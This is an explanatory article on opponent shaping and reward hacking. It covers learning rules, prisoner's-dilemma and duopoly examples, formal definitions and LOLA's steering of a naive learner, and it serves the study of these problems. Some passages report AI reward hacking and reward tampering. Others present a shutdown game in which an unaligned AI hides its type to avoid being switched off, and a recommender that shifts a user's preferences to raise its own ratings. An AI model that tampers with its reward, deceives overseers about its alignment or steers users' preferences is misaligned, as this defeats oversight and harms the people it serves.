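# Reward hacking by opponents: how a learning agent can steer another agent's preferences at its expense

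## Learning agents, rewards and the two games used as examples

Reward hacking by opponents can arise wherever several agents share an environment and at least one of them learns. An agent here is anything that chooses actions and adjusts its later choices to the results, such as a pricing program, a robot, a language model or a person. An agent learns from what happens to it, and other agents may cause much of that. One of them, the steering agent, can act so that the learner, its target, changes in ways that benefit the steering agent and harm the target. "Opponent" is a loose term here. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an early machine-learning paper on the subject, uses it for any other agent, including one it would be beneficial to cooperate with.

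### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this as a loop. The agent passes its information about its situation to its policy, which picks an action. The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its information, and the loop repeats. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the situation, often with some randomness. It can be a single probability or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the policy's parameters, usually written θ, and improving the policy means changing them.

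Reward is the number the agent receives after an action. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward signal defines the agent's goal but measures only immediate performance. For the long run one needs the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and gives later ones less weight:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read γ as the chance that the interaction continues for another step. At γ = 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues chose for the game described below, a reward of 3 in every round forever adds up to 3/(1 − 0.96) = 75, and a reward of 1 in every round adds up to 25. Multiplying these sums by 1 − γ gives averages per round, 3 and 1, which are easier to compare.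 Because rewards usually depend partly on chance, the agent tries to maximize the expected return, written V.

### The naive learner's step

Suppose the policy has a single parameter. The simplest way to improve it is to ask whether V would rise or fall if the parameter were slightly larger, and then to move it a little in the direction in which V rises, further where the slope is steep. With many parameters the list of slopes, one for each, is the gradient, and the rule is the same:

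new θ = old θ + δ × (gradient of V)

where δ is a small step size. Often nobody has a formula for V. The agent then estimates the slopes from experience, by playing many rounds and making the actions that preceded high returns more likely.

When two agents learn at once, the first agent's return, V¹(θ¹, θ²), depends on both policies, and both are changing. The naive learner, as Foerster and colleagues define it, computes the gradient with respect to θ¹ alone, treating θ² as fixed at its current value. At the next step it uses the new θ², but it doesn't consider that its own behaviour may have caused the change.

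An agent is a naive learner if its updates leave out the other agent's learning, even if its policy is a large network with a long memory that responds cleverly to what the other agent does within a game. An opponent that does take learning into account can exploit a naive learner.

### Behaviour, value estimates and learned reward

A learner can acquire three things from experience, and another agent can interfere with any of them. The example of a delivery robot that receives a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers shows how the three differ.

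A learning agent behaves according to its policy, which might give it a 70% chance of taking the river road and a 30% chance of taking the high street. Some learning methods adjust these probabilities directly and store nothing else.

Many methods also keep value estimates, which record how good each option seems. The robot might estimate that it can deliver 5 parcels an hour by the river road. If it then delivers only 3 in an hour, a common rule moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the new figure, to 4.8. The goal is still to deliver parcels, and only the estimate for one route has changed. If the bad hour was a fluke, further trips will push the estimate back up. But if the estimate falls low enough that the robot avoids the river road, the robot gets no new evidence to correct it.

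A learned reward is an estimate of the goal itself. Suppose the robot has no parcel counter and has to infer from customers' ratings what a good delivery is. If the customers who leave ratings care about speed and don't mention broken crockery, the robot will come to treat speed as the goal. Making more deliveries won't reveal the mistake, because the robot judges each one by the same wrong standard. Practice will make it faster, but it can learn to protect the crockery only if the feedback changes.

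A rival could therefore spoil a value estimate by blocking the river road on the days when the robot tries it, but it would have to influence the ratings to change the learned reward.

Learning a reward from people's judgements is now routine in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The preferences typically come as choices between two answers, A and B, to the same question. The reward model assigns each answer a score r and converts the gap between them into a probability:

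P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. The higher-scored option has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores have no natural zero because only the gaps between them affect the probabilities.

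*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic checkers among the possible sources of the judgements, and notes that the source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline form of this training, in which developers collect the comparisons once and then train on them, from an online form, in which new comparisons arrive during training. In the online form, whoever supplies the comparisons can influence the result repeatedly and react to what the model has already learned.

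A language model trained in this way may involve all three quantities. The model is the policy, the reward model holds the learned reward, and a common training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adds a value function, which predicts the return from the text written so far. Lambert separates reward models from value functions by what they predict and how developers train them. A reward model scores a whole answer and learns from comparisons, while a value function learns by regression on returns. He also warns that the boundaries between the types are not always sharp. The most important difference for this report is what can correct an error in each.

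### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The first example is the standard test case in this literature. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs are those in the appendix of Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, with the first player's payoff given first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
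| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, the player gets 4 instead of 3, and if the other defects, 1 instead of 0. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The slopes show what learning does here. Let p be the probability that the first player cooperates and q the probability that the second does. Averaging the four payoffs by their probabilities, the first player's expected payoff in a single round simplifies to

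V¹ = 1 − p + 3q

and the second player's to 1 − q + 3p. So a player's own cooperation costs it 1 and gives the other player 3. The slope of V¹ with respect to p is −1 at every point, which means that a naive learner lowers p at every step, however cooperative its partner is.

Both players start at one half, where each expects a payoff of 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and the step size is 0.1. The first player lowers p to 0.4, which would raise its payoff to 2.1 if q stayed fixed. But the second player makes the same calculation and lowers q to 0.4, which reduces the first player's payoff by 0.3, so both end the step with 1.8. Each player follows its own gradient correctly, but loses more from the other's change than it gains from its own. After five steps both probabilities are zero and both payoffs are 1.

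In the iterated game, the same two players play repeatedly, and cooperation is more likely because each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The policy of a player that remembers one round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it retaliates against defection.

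Whether cooperation is worthwhile for a learner depends on how strongly its partner retaliates against defection. Suppose the partner responds only to the learner's last move, and let d be how much likelier the partner is to cooperate after the learner has cooperated than after it has defected. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 3d, which is worth 3γd today. With γ at 0.96, cooperation is worthwhile only if d exceeds about 0.35. Tit-for-tat, where d is 1, easily meets this condition. But two learners that start from random policies don't tend to reward cooperation, so d is on average around zero and both begin to drift towards defection. As the partner comes to defect after every outcome, any responsiveness it had at the start disappears, which gives the learner even less reason to cooperate.

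Experiments support this. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs with pairs of naive learners that had one round of memory and access to the exact gradients. The learners averaged −1.98 per round, where mutual defection gives −2 and mutual cooperation −1. They describe defection as the outcome "with high probability", so it is not certain. Their payoffs cannbe rescaled to match the ones above. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, compared with 3 in the game above. The same calculation as before gives a threshold for d of about 0.52. Their game is less favourable to cooperation, so the result leaves open whether naive learners would do better with the more generous payoffs.

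Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the payoffs in the table with language models as players. Both were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024. Each received a description of the game and the last pair of moves, and had to answer with a single letter. They played 20-round episodes, and both updated with PPO after each one. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 games. Each player's payoff averaged 1.00 per round, which means both defected throughout. Since the models were small and could neither reason at length nor talk to each other, the result is better evidence about naive learning as a procedure than about how a current language model would play if simply asked to.

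### The duopoly

The second example was built for this reference and does not come from an experiment. Two firms sell the same product. Firm 1 chooses a quantity x₁ and firm 2 a quantity x₂, and the price is 12 minus the total. Production costs nothing, so firm i earns

xᵢ(12 − x₁ − x₂)

Economists call this kind of market Cournot competition, after Antoine Cournot, who in 1838 analysed two sellers of spring water. Each policy here is one number on a continuous scale, so a reader can work through a learning step by hand.

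The slope of firm 1's profit with respect to its own quantity is 12 − 2x₁ − x₂. Setting it to zero gives the firm's best reply to a rival whose quantity stays put:

x₁ = (12 − x₂)/2

The curve bends downwards, so this is a maximum. Firm 2's best reply is x₂ = (12 − x₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when x₁ = x₂ = 4. The price is then 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm earns 4 × 4 = 16. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own quantity, so this is a Nash equilibrium, like mutual defection in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

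As in that game, the firms could both do better. If each sold 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. But naive learners move away from this point. At (3, 3) the slope is 12 − 6 − 3 = 3, so with a step size of 0.1 each firm raises its quantity to 3.3. If only one firm had done this, it would have earned 3.3 × 5.7 = 18.81. Because both did, each earns 3.3 × 5.4 = 17.82. Each step shrinks the distance to 4 by 30%, so after ten steps both quantities are about 3.97 and both profits about 16.1. Firms that start with unequal quantities still approach 4, but more slowly, because the difference between them shrinks by only 10% per step.

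An opponent can steer a naive learner more directly in the duopoly than in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the slope the learner follows is −1 whatever its partner does, so the partner can change it only by making its later moves depend on earlier ones. In the duopoly, the slope depends directly on the rival's quantity. Each extra unit that firm 2 sells lowers firm 1's best reply by half a unit, so firm 2 can shift the quantity firm 1 is learning to sell just by choosing its own.

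## What it means to hack another agent's reward, and how this differs from ordinary reward hacking

In writing on opponent shaping, a person can be "reward hacked", meaning that an AI system steers her into preferences that benefit the system at her expense. In the older, ordinary sense, reward hacking happens when a learner maximises the wrong objective because its designers gave it that objective, without anyone steering it.

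### Ordinary reward hacking

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give the agent a proxy reward that they hope will track the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases in which optimising the proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward. One of its examples, from 2016, is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In another, a robot fooled the model that scored it by placing itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp.

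Their formal definition compares two reward functions. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the first and J₂(π) its expected return under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If the first function is the proxy and the second the true reward, an agent that moves from π to π′ raises its score but lowers the true reward. Suppose a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is not hackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can't raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms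 in total.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, every pair of proxy and true reward functions is hackable unless the two rank policies identically or one of them is constant. A hackable proxy could therefore cause harm, but training may not find the harmful policy. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still treats Skalse and colleagues' definition as canonical, but calls it particularly strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should also separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the true reward, and specify how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

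When applied to opponents, the definition also fails to distinguish steering from a partial conflict of interest, because it does not specify whose rewards the two functions are or who does the optimising. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the first player lowers its own payoff by cooperating more and raises the second player's three times as fast, so the two payoffs are a hackable pair. The same is true for any two players whose interests partly conflict, whether or not one has steered the other.

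### Reward tampering

A learner can also tamper with its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task the user wants done, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Tampering means influencing the process that connects the two.

Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The reward the agent receives for each kind of object depends on a setting, which the agent can switch between −1 and +1 by standing on it. The settings wrongly reward rocks at the start, but the user corrects them if the agent walks past. The best policy for a standard reinforcement learner, however, is to switch both settings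 to +1 and push every object into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

Everitt and colleagues include feedback tampering, in which the agent interferes with the feedback that trains its reward function, in their definition of reward tampering. They exclude "gaming", where the agent exploits a reward function without changing it. Skalse and colleagues instead treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They also find the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects are visible in the environment.

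On either view, the agent that interferes with the reward is the one that receives it, but other agents can interfere with it too. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents give rewards directly to one another, and cooperation emerged as a result. The paper leaves open how to prevent an agent from misusing these rewards to exploit others, and suggests research on tampering as a place to look for an answer.

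### Losing with the right reward

The duopoly shows what is new when an opponent is involved. At the equilibrium, each firm sells 4 and earns 16. Suppose firm 2 raises its quantity to 5 and keeps it there. The price drops to 3, so firm 2 earns 15 and firm 1 earns 12. Firm 1 is a naive learner, and the slope of its profit is now 12 − 8 − 5 = −1, so it cuts its quantity until it sells 3.5. The price rises to 3.5, and firm 2 then earns 17.5 while firm 1 earns 12.25.

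Firm 1's reward is its profit, which is what its owners want it to maximise. It also learned correctly, since cutting its output against a rival that sells 5 raised its profit from 12 to 12.25. Yet it earns 3.75 less than it did before firm 2 moved, and its own learning made firm 2's move profitable. Had firm 1 stayed at 4, firm 2 would have kept earning 15 and had a reason to return to 4 as well. The usual remedy for reward hacking is a better reward function, but here the designers would have nothing to correct.

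| | Ordinary reward hacking | Reward tampering | Hacking by an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The learner | The learner | Another agent |
| Whose learning is exploited | Nobody else's; the learner's own training follows a faulty score | The learner's own, when it interferes with the feedback that trains its reward | The target's |
| What is altered | Only the learner's policy; the reward function stays as written | The reward function, its inputs or the feedback behind it | The target's behaviour, value estimates or learned reward |
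| Who gains | The learner, by the proxy | The learner, by the observed reward | The steering agent, by its own reward |
| Who loses | Designers and users | Designers and users | The target, or whoever it acts for, by the original reward |
| Was the loser's reward badly specified? | Yes, the proxy failed to capture it | Not necessarily; it may have been right until the learner changed it | Not necessarily; it may be correct throughout |

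### Incentives to influence, manipulate and cooperate

Work on causal models of games comes closest to a formal account of the opponent case. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) pointed out that when AI assistants learn their goals from people, one agent may gain by manipulating a person so that a different agent learns the wrong goal. In an informal summary under the same title, Ward (2022) defines a manipulation incentive as an incentive to influence a target's action in a way that lowers the target's utility, and a cooperation incentive as an incentive to influence it in a way that raises that utility.

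Both rest on the notion of an influence incentive, which Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, give in symbols. Let e be a Nash equilibrium. Now let the steering agent S switch to some policy s′ that is not a best reply, and let c be any outcome in which the other players respond to s′ as well as they can. At e, S has an incentive to influence a variable X if there is an s′ for which

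X(e) ≠ X(c) for every such c

where X(e) is the probability distribution of X under e. Put simply, X would have turned out differently if S had played worse than it could.

Ward gives the other two definitions only in words, but they carry over to this notation. Let Dᵀ be the target's decision and Uᵀ its expected utility:

manipulation incentive: Dᵀ(e) ≠ Dᵀ(c) and Uᵀ(e) < Uᵀ(c)

cooperation incentive: Dᵀ(e) ≠ Dᵀ(c) and Uᵀ(e) > Uᵀ(c)

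Ward and colleagues illustrate influence with a shutdown game. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with its human overseer or not, and only the system knows which. It chooses whether to help people. The overseer sees the choice and decides whether to shut the system down. She gets 1 for leaving an aligned system on or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 for either mistake. The system gets 1 if its choice suits its type and −1 if it doesn't, and it also gains 10 if it stays on or loses 10 if it is shut down.

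In the equilibrium they examine, the system always helps, whatever its type, and the overseer never shuts it down. She is right half the time, so her average payoff is 0. If the system helped only when it was aligned, her best reply would be to shut it down whenever it didn't help, and her payoff would always be 1. The system therefore has an influence incentive over her decision. It also has a manipulation incentive, because her payoff is lower in the equilibrium than it would be if the system helped only when aligned.

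This isn't a definition of hacking another agent's reward, partly because the overseer doesn't have to learn over time. She just makes her best reply to a policy that hides what she needs to know.

The comparison is also too permissive, because it allows any s′. At the duopoly's equilibrium of (4, 4), where neither firm is steering the other, firm 2 has both a manipulation incentive and a cooperation incentive. It has a manipulation incentive because if it sold 3, firm 1 would reply with 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 16. It also has a cooperation incentive because if it sold 5, firm 1 would reply with 3.5 and earn 12.25.

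The steering agent may gain nothing from the target's error. Ward notes that influence incentives include side effects. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a system is rewarded for accurate predictions about a diamond in a vault, and it reports them in coordinates too precise for a person to understand. The person has to guess whether the diamond is there, and is right half the time instead of always. By the definitions above, this is a manipulation incentive, although the system's reward doesn't depend on the person's guess.

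The 2022 version requires the target to lose, but doesn't require the manipulator to gain. An earlier version requires that the manipulator could gain, but doesn't require the target to lose. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) represents a manipulation incentive as two paths in a causal diagram. One runs from the manipulator's decision through the target's decision to the manipulator's reward, which means the manipulator can gain from what the target does. The other runs from the manipulator's decision to the target's reward, which shows only that the manipulator can affect that reward, for better or worse. An agent that helps the target would therefore also qualify.

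### Four conditions

Hacking another agent's reward requires learning, influence, gain and loss, measured against a fixed baseline. A natural baseline is what a naive learner would do in the steering agent's place. Call that behaviour a₀, and let θ₀ be what the target learns when it meets a₀. Let a be what the steering agent does instead, and θₐ what the target then learns. With Vˢ and Vᵀ for the returns of the steering agent and the target, the conditions are:

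influence: θₐ ≠ θ₀

gain: Vˢ(a, θₐ) > Vˢ(a₀, θ₀) ≥ Vˢ(a, θ₀)

loss: Vᵀ(a, θₐ) < Vᵀ(a₀, θ₀), by the target's original reward

The second half of the gain condition requires that the steering agent would not have gained if the target had carried on as before, so the gain must depend on the target's learning. In the duopoly, 17.5 > 16 ≥ 15 for firm 2 and 12.25 < 16 for firm 1, so all the conditions hold.

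Honest persuasion usually doesn't count as reward hacking, because it doesn't leave the target worse off. An adviser may change a client's mind and earn a commission, but the client is normally better off for knowing the truth. Ward and colleagues prove a version of this for two players. If the adviser can affect the client's utility only through the client's decision, the client does best when the adviser's policy is truthful. Under their standard of truthfulness, withholding a report counts as deception if the target would have acted differently after reading it, so an adviser who mentions only the facts that favour an expensive product may fail the standard without saying anything false.

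Teaching can change another agent's behavior and preferences, as hacking does, but it need not leave that agent worse off. A violin teacher changes what her pupil does and perhaps what he enjoys, and she earns a fee for it, but he gains too if he wanted to play the violin. A pupil who came only to please his parents and ends up devoted to music is harder to classify, because whether he lost depends on whether he is judged by his original preferences or his later ones. Opponent shaping can also be used to bring about cooperation, so hacking is only one of its uses. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their language-model agents both to bring about cooperation and to exploit opponents, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* presents the technique as a way both to induce cooperation and to extort.

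A single threat influences the victim's choice, to the threatener's gain and the victim's loss, but it may involve no learning. A shopkeeper who pays a racketeer understands the situation and gives in. The racketeer can have a manipulation incentive in Ward's sense without this being hacking. It becomes hacking if the racketeer punishes and spares the shopkeeper over many weeks until the shopkeeper pays out of habit, or if the threat corrupts what someone else learns. In Ward and colleagues' example, a threat makes a person withhold truthful feedback from the assistant that is learning her goals.

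Plain competition hurts rivals and changes what they learn. When both firms in the duopoly move from 3 to 3.3, each lowers the other's profit. But each is doing exactly what a naive learner would do, so a equals a₀ and there is no steering. Real cases are harder to classify because a price cut can win customers immediately and also teach a rival to stay out of the market. On this definition, only the part of the cut beyond what immediate profit justifies can count as steering, and an outsider would struggle to estimate that part.

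The conditions leave out covertness and intent, which many accounts of manipulation include. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sorts such accounts along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Gain and loss correspond roughly to incentives and harm. Covertness can't be essential here, since firm 2's quantity is public and the steering works anyway. Requiring intent would exclude a pricing program that found the profitable quantity by trial and error, although its rival would lose just as much. Ward and colleagues avoid intent because attributing beliefs and intentions to artificial agents is contentious. Without intent, however, the definition can't separate a deliberate exploiter from an accidental one, which matters for assigning blame.

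*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cautions that an agent may have an incentive and never act on it. This caution applies to all the definitions based on incentives. The four conditions describe something that has happened, so an incentive alone doesn't satisfy them.

### What changes inside the target

The opponent can alter the target's behaviour, its value estimates or its learned reward. In the duopoly, only Firm 1's behaviour changed. Its quantity fell from 4 to 3.5, and it stores no value estimates or learned reward that the opponent could alter.

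*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes opponent shaping as an attempt to manipulate another agent's Q-values, the returns it expects from taking each action in a given situation. The shaping agent does this by selectively rewarding or punishing the other agent's actions. If an action's Q-value falls, the other agent becomes less likely to choose it. Blocking the river road affects the delivery robot in this way, whereas corrupting its customers' ratings would alter its learned reward.

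Strictly speaking, only that last kind of steering changes preferences. A preference ranks outcomes, while a value estimate is closer to a belief about which action leads to which outcome. One test is what the target would choose if it knew all the consequences of its options. Firm 1 would still rather earn 16 than 12.25. The robot that avoids the river road would go back to it if it learned the road was clear. But the robot with the corrupted ratings would still choose speed even if it knew about every broken plate, because by its standard the plates don't matter.

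Rewards that one agent gives another are harder to classify. In *PIMbot* (2023), an adversarial robot sends other learning robots a constant positive incentive that is far larger than the rest of their reward. The robots haven't inferred a new goal, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best. Any harm would have to come through the learning procedure, which can fail to pick up small differences in reward next to a very large number, so this case belongs with those involving value estimates. If the incentive depended on the action, however, a robot built to maximise whatever reward it receives would really be pursuing a different goal, and its loss would show only when measured by its original reward.

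Changing an agent's behaviour is different from changing its preferences, though there is a reasonable case for equating them. The two changes can look identical from outside, and economists often infer preferences from choices, as do assistants that infer a person's goals from her actions. Ward's summary includes a proof of how little behaviour can reveal. If a manipulator can make a target follow any policy, and doesn't care which targets end up with which policies, an observer learns nothing about the target's reward from watching it. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't rule it out. But the proof counts against equating behaviour with preferences, because the target's reward stays the same while its behaviour stops revealing it, which is possible only if the two are separate.

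The looser usage is easier to justify for language models and people. A language model in use may have no reward model attached, in which case its only identifiable preferences are its dispositions to answer one way or another. The strict test often can't be run on people, because nobody knows what a person would choose with full information. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's "cognitive state" by one parameter, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, without trying to separate them. It makes sense to talk of steered preferences in such cases, though better information may still undo the change.

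### An assistant that influences its own judge

The categories overlap when an AI system learns from a person's reactions and can also change that person. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

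A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will accept the first −100 to collect the later rewards. Over three steps of exposure it receives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, though those steps are worth −300 by Bob's original standard. Carroll and colleagues find that the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him every time.

For the developers, this is ordinary reward hacking, because they wanted to serve Bob but optimised a score that diverged from his interests. It also resembles feedback tampering, since the system changed the source of its reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a suspected real case, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. They would count it as tampering if the intended task was to serve useful content. For Bob, this is hacking by an opponent. Another agent changed how he evaluates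 things and gained by it, leaving him worse off by his original reward, even though that reward was not badly specified.

Users can also influence the systems that act for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) analyses the incentives that users of learning algorithms have to manipulate their own agents. An agent working from false information about its user's goals has clearly been steered. But if the user benefits, the loss condition isn't met, because the user is the one whose interests the agent was built to serve.

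Bob's case has no such easy answer. Carroll and colleagues observe that the story can be changed to make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether Bob was corrupted or educated. Checking the quality of his feedback wouldn't help either, because his later ratings are sincere. He really does value what he now sees at 100.

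## Steering another agent through its next learning step

A firm that sells more than its equilibrium quantity can profit from the way its rival adapts, but it has to find out how much more to sell. Trial and error works poorly because the extra sales lose money until the rival reacts. An agent using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead predicts the other agent's next update and takes it into account when choosing its own policy.

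### The return after the other agent's update

Where a naive learner treats θ² as fixed, a LOLA agent maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the other agent has taken one more naive step. It predicts that step as

Δθ² = η × ∂V²/∂θ²

where ∂V²/∂θ² is the slope of the other agent's return with respect to its own parameter, and η is the step size the LOLA agent expects it to use. For a small step, the return afterwards is close to

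V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² × ∂V¹/∂θ²

which is the present return plus the size of the update times what each unit of it is worth to the LOLA agent. The agent then needs the slope of this sum with respect to θ¹. Foerster and colleagues use

∂V¹/∂θ¹ + (∂Δθ²/∂θ¹) × (∂V¹/∂θ²)

The part before the plus sign is the slope a naive learner follows. The product after it is the shaping term, in which ∂Δθ²/∂θ¹ measures how far the other agent's next update shifts when θ¹ changes a little, and ∂V¹/∂θ² measures how much the LOLA agent gains or loses when the other agent's parameter changes. If either factor is zero, the LOLA agent has no reason to steer. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the first player can't shift the second player's update, so a LOLA agent learns exactly as a naive learner does.

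The full derivative has one more term, Δθ² × ∂²V¹/∂θ¹∂θ², because changing θ¹ also changes how much the coming update to θ² affects V¹. Foerster and colleagues dropped this cross term because they wanted to influence the direction of the other agent's learning, and they left its effect to future work. The term makes a large difference when both agents steer.

### One steering firm

In the duopoly, let firm 1 steer and firm 2 be the naive learner. The slope of firm 2's profit is 12 − x₁ − 2x₂, so firm 1 expects firm 2 to change its quantity by h(12 − x₁ − 2x₂), where h is the anticipated step size. Each extra unit that firm 1 sells lowers this expected change by h. Each extra unit that firm 2 sells lowers the price by 1, which costs firm 1 its whole quantity, x₁. The shaping term is therefore (−h) × (−x₁) = h·x₁, and firm 1 stops adjusting when

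12 − 2x₁ − x₂ + h·x₁ = 0

Firm 2 ends up at its best reply, x₂ = (12 − x₁)/2. Putting this into firm 1's condition gives

x₁ = 6/(1.5 − h)

| h | Firm 1 sells | Firm 2 sells | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 16.53 | 14.88 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At h = 0.5, firm 1 earns 18, the most it can earn against a rival that always makes its best reply. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, the result when one player commits first and the other responds. Firm 1 reaches this outcome without being able to commit, by relying on its rival's learning.

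The slope of firm 2's profit falls by 2 for every unit it adds, so a naive firm with a step size of 0.5 reaches its best reply in a single step, and a prediction one step ahead captures its whole response. Suppose firm 2 learns at that speed, and firm 1 starts from (4, 4) with a step size of 0.1 for its own quantity. Firm 1's ordinary slope is zero and its shaping term is 2, so it raises its quantity to 4.2. Its profit first falls from 16 to 4.2 × 3.8 = 15.96. One step later, firm 2 has cut its output to 3.9, and firm 1, now selling 4.37, earns 16.3.

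If firm 2 instead learns in steps of 0.1, a LOLA firm with the correct h earns only 16.53, because it anticipates the next small step but none of the later ones. A larger h would earn it more, but only up to a point. At h = 0.75 the steering firm is back to earning 16 and has only pushed its rival's profit down to 4. At h = 1 it expects firm 2 to withdraw one unit for every unit it adds, which would keep the price from falling. It acts on that wrong prediction and keeps expanding until the price is zero and neither firm makes a profit.

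As in the earlier duopoly example, the target's reward never changes and the target learns nothing false. At h = 0.5, the case still meets all the conditions for hacking another agent's reward. Firm 2 earns 9 instead of 16, and firm 1 earns 18 instead of the 12 it would have earned if firm 2 had stayed at 4.

### Two steering firms

If both firms use LOLA with h = 0.5, then by symmetry they sell the same quantity x. Each firm's condition becomes 12 − 3x + 0.5x = 0, so x = 4.8. The price is 2.4 and each firm earns 11.52, compared with 16 if both were naive.

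At (4.8, 4.8), each firm expects the other to cut its output by 1.2 in the next step, as a naive learner would. Neither firm makes this cut, because neither is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022), a later paper on the method, calls LOLA inconsistent because its assumption that the opponent is a naive learner is wrong for any other kind of opponent, including another LOLA agent.

Restoring the cross term makes the outcome worse when both firms steer. With h = 0.5, each firm's condition reduces to 6 − x = 0, so each produces 6, the Stackelberg leader's quantity, whatever its rival sells. Each expects the other to cut its output to 3, but when both produce 6, the price is zero. If only one firm steers, the result doesn't change, because the cross term is proportional to the naive firm's update, which is zero once that firm has settled.

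The table shows these profits alongside results from an iterated prisoner's dilemma experiment by Foerster and colleagues. In that experiment, each player receives −1 per round when both cooperate and −2 when both defect.

| | Both naive | One steers (steering agent first) | Both steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duopoly, LOLA without the cross term | 16, 16 | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |
| Duopoly, LOLA with the cross term | 16, 16 | 18, 9 | 0, 0 |
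| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

Suppose each firm in the duopoly could choose its learning rule. Without the cross term, a firm should steer if its rival is naive, since it earns 18 instead of 16, and also if its rival steers, since it earns 11.52 instead of 9. Both firms would earn more if neither steered, so the choice of learning rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma. With the cross term, a firm facing a steering rival should stay naive and earn 9, because it would earn nothing if it also steered.

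### Do equal agents end up helping each other?

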